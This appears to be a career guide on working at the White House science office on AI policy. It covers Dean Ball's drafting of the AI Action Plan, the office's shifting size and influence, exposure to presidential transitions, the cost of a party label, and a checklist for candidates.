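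- **It put pressure on states.** The plan recommends that agencies consider a state's AI laws when they award AI-related funding. The text says that the government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it doesn't say how an agency should recognise one.
- **OSTP was too small to see it through.** Statecraft's interviewer doubted that such a small office could keep agencies to so many recommendations, and gave the example of a request that intelligence agencies monitor Chinese AI companies. Ball largely agreed. He said that OSTP would have to hire people who knew their way around agencies, and that recommendations get carried out when they have deadlines or when the president is about to speak about them.
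- **Some of it was vague.** Ball conceded this as well, on subjects such as security standards for government data centres. He put it down to the pace of the technology and the three months he had.

The plan's effect is harder to judge. Ball says that in his last few weeks many more agencies asked for OSTP's view, and that some cited the plan to justify work it had not directly called for. He is assessing his own work, and an agency can cite a plan to support something it already meant to do. Still, his account suggests that agencies found it useful to be seen following the plan, which is most of what a document without legal force can achieve.

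### An ordinary day

Ball had to fit the drafting around a constant flow of other requests. In Hyperdimensional he lists what might reach an AI adviser before lunch on the first day:

- A senior State Department official will speak in Indonesia tomorrow, and OSTP has two hours to clear the remarks.
- A department has $27 million left over for modernising its technology, must spend it within three months, and wants to know what the White House would recommend. Several laws restrict how it can use the money.
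- Three countries with large economies are sending delegations next week to discuss working together on AI, and someone has to decide what the United States wants from them.
- There is a briefing on semiconductor strategy tomorrow morning, with an invitation to speak.
- Three congressional offices want technical help with draft laws.
- Twenty-seven interest groups and lobbyists have asked for meetings.

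Ball says a new arrival may have 20 or 30 minutes to think about each request, but only ten by the second week and at most five by the end of the first month. The list seems to be a composite, and he worked in an unusually small OSTP during a busy year, so other advisers may have had an easier time. Venkatasubramanian describes more consultation and less rush in the Biden office, although he too had a second subject, misinformation, which he found much harder than the Blueprint.

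Both men spent most of their time on drafting, meetings and persuasion, and neither describes much technical work. They did need to understand AI well enough to answer questions quickly and to notice when a proposal made no sense. Ball concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas and that people should arrive with theirs already worked out. Someone who wants to do research would probably find the job frustrating.

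### OSTP's AI work in late 2026

OSTP's largest current AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* describes its core as a single platform built on federal datasets and the Energy Department's supercomputers. The energy secretary is responsible for building the platform, while OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, has a general leadership role, according to NEI Magazine's *Trump launches Genesis AI science drive*. OSTP's staff therefore mainly coordinate the agencies that take part.

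The mission had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money is to come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities. Total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, so some of this may come at the expense of other science. At the same hearing, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed National Science Foundation grants, and he said he was not aware of the details. OSTP doesn't control that money, but its staff have to prepare their director for questions like these.

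OSTP has also been involved in the dispute over state AI laws. To protect AI companies from what the administration considers a costly mixture of state rules, a December 2025 executive order directed Kratsios and the special adviser for AI and crypto to draft a proposal for Congress that would override many of those rules with a national policy. Trump released a legislative framework in March 2026, according to *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet that accompanied a June 2026 order on innovation and security in advanced AI. Anyone preparing for an interview would do well to read the June order and check whether it sets OSTP any deadlines.

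In August 2026 OSTP published the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (White House, 2026), which Congress requires from OSTP's director after each new National Security Strategy. It names AI and autonomy as one of three priorities for military advantage, alongside undersea and space technology. It also updates OSTP's list of technologies critical to national security and refers agencies to a separate memorandum on research priorities for the fiscal 2028 budget.

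The new list has 15 technology areas, with 12 subfields under AI. It leaves out open-weight AI, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that the strategy does not claim its lists are complete. Stan also reported that OSTP still had to produce an AI plan, and expected that plan to settle the status of open-weight models.

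## Judging whether to go, and when

Career guides recommend OSTP to people who want to work on AI policy, but they base this on judgement and do not measure what its staff achieve. The value of a post there also depends heavily on who is president and can change within a single term.

### What the career guides say

The clearest recommendation comes from 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, in which the nonprofit picks five offices in the Executive Office of the President that it would "guess" are especially good choices for AI policy. They are the White House Office, OMB, the NSC, OSTP and the Office of the Vice President, and it does not rank them. It gives three grounds for the choice:

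- how much the offices have influenced technology policy in the past
- how much formal and informal power they have
- how well they build "career capital", its term for the knowledge, contacts and credibility that help someone get later jobs

OSTP's influence on policy from 2022 to 2025 is a strong reason to work there. Its formal power is a weak one, since it has almost none outside research security, and its informal power depends on the president. Career capital is probably the safest of the three reasons. According to 80,000 Hours, former White House staff often move to senior agency jobs or think tanks, or return later in more senior political roles.

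That last claim is about the White House as a whole, and 80,000 Hours gives no figures for it. Figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because White House offices hire people whose careers are already going well. Most staff arrive with years of experience in Congress, agencies or think tanks, and 41% of mid-level and senior staff under Biden had Ivy League degrees. A former OSTP adviser who does well afterwards might have done just as well after two years at the Commerce Department.

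80,000 Hours acknowledges that White House jobs are short and intense, and that staff constantly react to headlines, often depend on persuading agencies to act, and see little of how those agencies carry out policy. It calls its choices best guesses that a change in politics could overturn, and warns in a separate review of government careers that advice about particular agencies goes out of date quickly.

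The organisation also aims specifically to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Someone mainly interested in discrimination, research funding or economic growth could accept all of its reasoning and still choose a different office.

The other guide candidates are likely to find is the OSTP entry in *US Federal Agency Profiles*, a series of narrated guides from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the Horizon Fellowship. The entry covers OSTP's structure, its work on AI and biosecurity, and how to get a job there, but has no section on whether working there is a good idea. Horizon's profile of the Executive Office of the President does have such a section, in which the narrator spends about two and a half minutes on the advantages and four on the disadvantages.

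Horizon last updated the OSTP entry on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, so it is more useful on the office's history than on its present influence. It is also not a fully independent second opinion, since 80,000 Hours refers its readers to Horizon's guides.

The two guides are reason enough to shortlist OSTP, but a candidate can't use them to judge whether a particular post in a particular year is better than a job at another agency.

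### How the office grows and shrinks

OSTP's size has changed a lot from one president to the next. These figures are all meant to include everyone working there, regardless of who paid them, but some are much more reliable than others.

| Date | President | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Trump | 71 | OSTP's own breakdown, in Blevins and Roan |
| October 2022 | Biden | 136 | A staff list that OSTP published |
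| Biden years, no exact date | Biden | 150 | What former staff told Dean Ball |
| August 2025 | Trump | 25 or 30 | Ball's estimate when he left |

If Ball's estimate is right, the office lost about four-fifths of its people in under three years. The number on OSTP's own payroll changed much less, so most of those who left must have been detailees, fellows and others whom other organizations paid.

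How large an OSTP the president wants matters to anyone who hopes to come on loan, because a president can expand the office at little cost to its budget by borrowing people and shrink it by sending them back. Ball told Statecraft that Trump prefers to run the government through cabinet secretaries he knows well, and that the whole White House staff was much smaller than Biden's. Under such a president, there are fewer places for borrowed staff.

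Ball also argued that OSTP under Michael Kratsios did "considerably more" than Biden's OSTP. He attributed this to disputes over territory among extra staff. If the office had ten people on biosecurity and ten on biotechnology, he said, they would spend much of their time fighting over who handled which issues.

This is plausible, but Ball was judging his own employer, offered no measure of output, and knew the Biden office mainly from what its former staff had told him. The two offices also had different aims, and comparing their AI strategies would leave out most of what the Biden office was trying to do. Mulligan (2023), in *Remarks of Principal Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer Deirdre K. Mulligan*, described that office's purpose as using science and technology to advance health, prosperity, security, environmental quality and justice.

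Some former Biden officials seem to agree with Ball about speed. On the morning he interviewed Ball for Statecraft, Santi Ruiz had spoken to several who wished they had been more aware of how little time they had to set the president's agenda. They regretted their pace, though, not the size of their staff. Ball himself thought OSTP would need more people to see the *AI Action Plan* carried out.

A small office is harder to get into but may give each person more responsibility. Within weeks of arriving, Ball was leading the drafting of the administration's main AI strategy. In an office of 136 people, he would probably have had to share that role.

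### How influence moves within a term

Ball's position improved sharply while agencies were still reviewing the action plan, though he did little to bring this about. He told Statecraft that OSTP is usually the "little brother" of the NSC staff on technology. In late May 2025, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, reorganised the NSC staff. Many technology issues that the two offices had shared went to OSTP by default, and anything connected with AI went to Ball. He might, for example, inherit a half-finished executive order and have to circulate it among the agencies and work out what it should say.

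The change also left OSTP with a weaker coalition behind it when it dealt with agencies, because the NSC staff were less involved. Even a cabinet secretary finds it hard to resist a proposal that every senior White House official supports. Ball thought the office had gained status inside the White House and perhaps lost some outside it. This is only one person's account, but he had no obvious reason to invent the drawback.

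OSTP did not gain control of every AI issue. According to Ball, White House staff under Biden heavily influenced the export controls on AI chips, while Trump's White House generally left such rules to the Commerce Department. Someone who wanted to work on chip exports in 2025 would have done better to apply to Commerce.

By 2026 the lead on AI had moved again, first to Susie Wiles and then in October to Jay Clayton's "Super Intelligence Force". Trump announced the group after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Because its members are so senior, OSTP is unlikely to make the final decision on anything the group takes up.

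OSTP still has its legal duties, the yearly research priorities and its part in the Genesis Mission. It also works on issues that border on AI policy. The White House's *Science* page lists among the office's memoranda a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, a subject Trump told OSTP in May 2025 to revisit. It is unclear how much say OSTP keeps over AI companies and the risks of their most advanced models.

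The October change therefore probably makes little difference to the value of a post on AI for science. It matters more to candidates who want to work on policy towards the leading AI companies. They would benefit from finding out whether OSTP staff attend Clayton's meetings, and in what role.

### Who is most exposed when the president changes

Everyone at OSTP has to advance the president's policies, whatever their own views, but a change of president affects some staff much more than others.

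| Role | What happens at a transition | What the person can fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | Normally leaves by inauguration day | Nothing, unless arranged privately |
| Career staff | Can stay, but may have to change subject or reverse earlier work | The same post |
| Detailee | The new leadership may end or renew the loan | A permanent job at the home agency |
| IPA assignee | The same as for a detailee | A job at the home institution |
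| Fellow | The term may end anyway; a renewal is uncertain | Usually nothing permanent |

Detailees are usually the safest group in this table, but their home agencies are under the same president and may also be facing cuts or other problems. An official who came to OSTP from the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2026 would return to an agency whose budget the administration wanted to cut by more than half.

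The law requires agencies to hire and promote career staff on merit, a protection that political appointees lack. 80,000 Hours notes that some analysts think recent Trump administration policies bring political vetting into career hiring too. Even without vetting, a new administration can change what career staff at OSTP work on. A civil servant who spent 2024 on Biden's AI order could have kept their job in 2025 but lost most of that work.

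Someone who starts a one-year fellowship in summer 2027 would finish before the next inauguration, in January 2029. Someone who starts in summer 2028 would spend the first half of the year in an administration that was winding down and the second half in a new one that was still hiring. That's a poor time to try to finish a policy, though it could be an excellent time to learn how a transition works.

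### What former staff did next

Ball spent about four months in the White House, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, and left in August 2025, soon after the AI Action Plan came out. He kept his stay short on purpose because he thought his strengths were in writing and persuading, not in seeing the plan carried out. He is now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, according to Lawfare's *Dean W. Ball*, and still writes his newsletter.

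Ball began writing about AI full time only in January 2024 and was in the White House the following year, but he had already spent ten years at policy think tanks. His route might be reasonable to copy for someone new to AI, but probably not for someone new to policy.

Kratsios was US Chief Technology Officer in Trump's first term and later acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering, according to Statecraft's roundup of its interviews. He returned to government in 2025 as OSTP's director. His career fits the pattern 80,000 Hours describes, in which people come back at a higher level, but he had to wait four years for his party to win back the White House.

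Suresh Venkatasubramanian helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and within three months of its launch he was speaking publicly about it as a Brown University computer scientist. An academic with a university post to return to has less to lose from a short stay than someone who must find a new job afterwards.

Tom Kalil, the second most senior official in Obama's OSTP, worked on science and technology broadly, not mainly on AI. 80,000 Hours credits him with 16 years in the White House, which must cover at least two presidencies. He told 80,000 Hours that he got so many lines into presidents' speeches by finding out who was writing the speech, going to see them and asking them to add the line. That skill is useful under any president, but he could use it in the White House only under a president who would hire him.

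These four men are a poor sample because all of them are well known, and people whose time at OSTP led nowhere seldom give interviews about it. Their careers show that a short stay need not do harm and that returning is possible, but not how often either happens or how much OSTP itself contributed.

### The cost of a party label

A political appointment associates someone with the president's party even after the job ends. Appointees may find it easier to get work from that party and its think tanks for years afterwards, but much harder to get a political post under the other party. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) describes party affiliation as a prerequisite for some jobs and a barrier to others.

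Smaller signs of party affiliation can count too, especially for jobs with strict vetting. In its guide to the policy landscape, 80,000 Hours mentions donating to a campaign, interning for a member of Congress, registering with a party and joining a partisan student group. It thinks a party label can often be worth the drawbacks, but that people should choose one knowingly. Someone who gave $50 to a candidate at university may have taken on a label without realizing it.

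Detailees and career staff have a better defence, since their jobs are formally nonpartisan and they can say they would have served any president. This probably protects them with most employers, though perhaps not with everyone they know. In Hyperdimensional's *What It's Like to Work at the White House*, Ball recalls that nearly everyone he had ever met seemed to get in touch when news of his job got out, some of them to condemn him.

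Party is also an imperfect guide to policy. Ball argued before he joined that Trump's administration might take AI safety more seriously than a Democratic one would, and he told Statecraft in 2025 that he still thought so. In his view, Democrats have to show how an issue affects each group in their coalition, while Republicans respond more readily to large, simple goals, which could include keeping humans in control of AI. Many Democrats would reject this description of their party, and the goal Trump set for the action plan was American dominance in AI. Candidates would learn more from an administration's orders and budgets than from either party's reputation.

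### A checklist before accepting

- **Has the president or a senior official asked OSTP for something specific?** Ball had an order from the president and a deadline of 180 days. A candidate should ask what the team must produce, who wants it and by when. Job titles are a poor substitute. Ball expected to need promotion to "special assistant to the president" and found that nobody cared, although the highest rank, Assistant to the President, does matter.
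- **How much of the term is left?** In December 2026 Trump has just over two years. A security clearance can take from a few months to more than a year, so someone who applies now and waits a year would have about 13 months. Ball also suspected that administrations become harder to join with new ideas as they age, because established staff come to see newcomers as competition.
- **Could the candidate argue for the president's AI policy in a meeting, including the parts they dislike?** They will have to. If the honest answer is no, a think tank or a congressional office would be a better choice. Anyone who hopes to change the policy from inside should ask former staff for an example of someone at the same level who did.
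- **Is there a job to go back to?** Detailees and IPA assignees should get the terms of their return in writing. Appointees and fellows should have savings or a likely next employer, and should assume that the post could end early.
- **Which future jobs would the post rule out?** Someone who wants to work for both parties should prefer a detail, a career post or a fellowship to a political appointment. Someone already identified with the president's party gives up little by accepting one.
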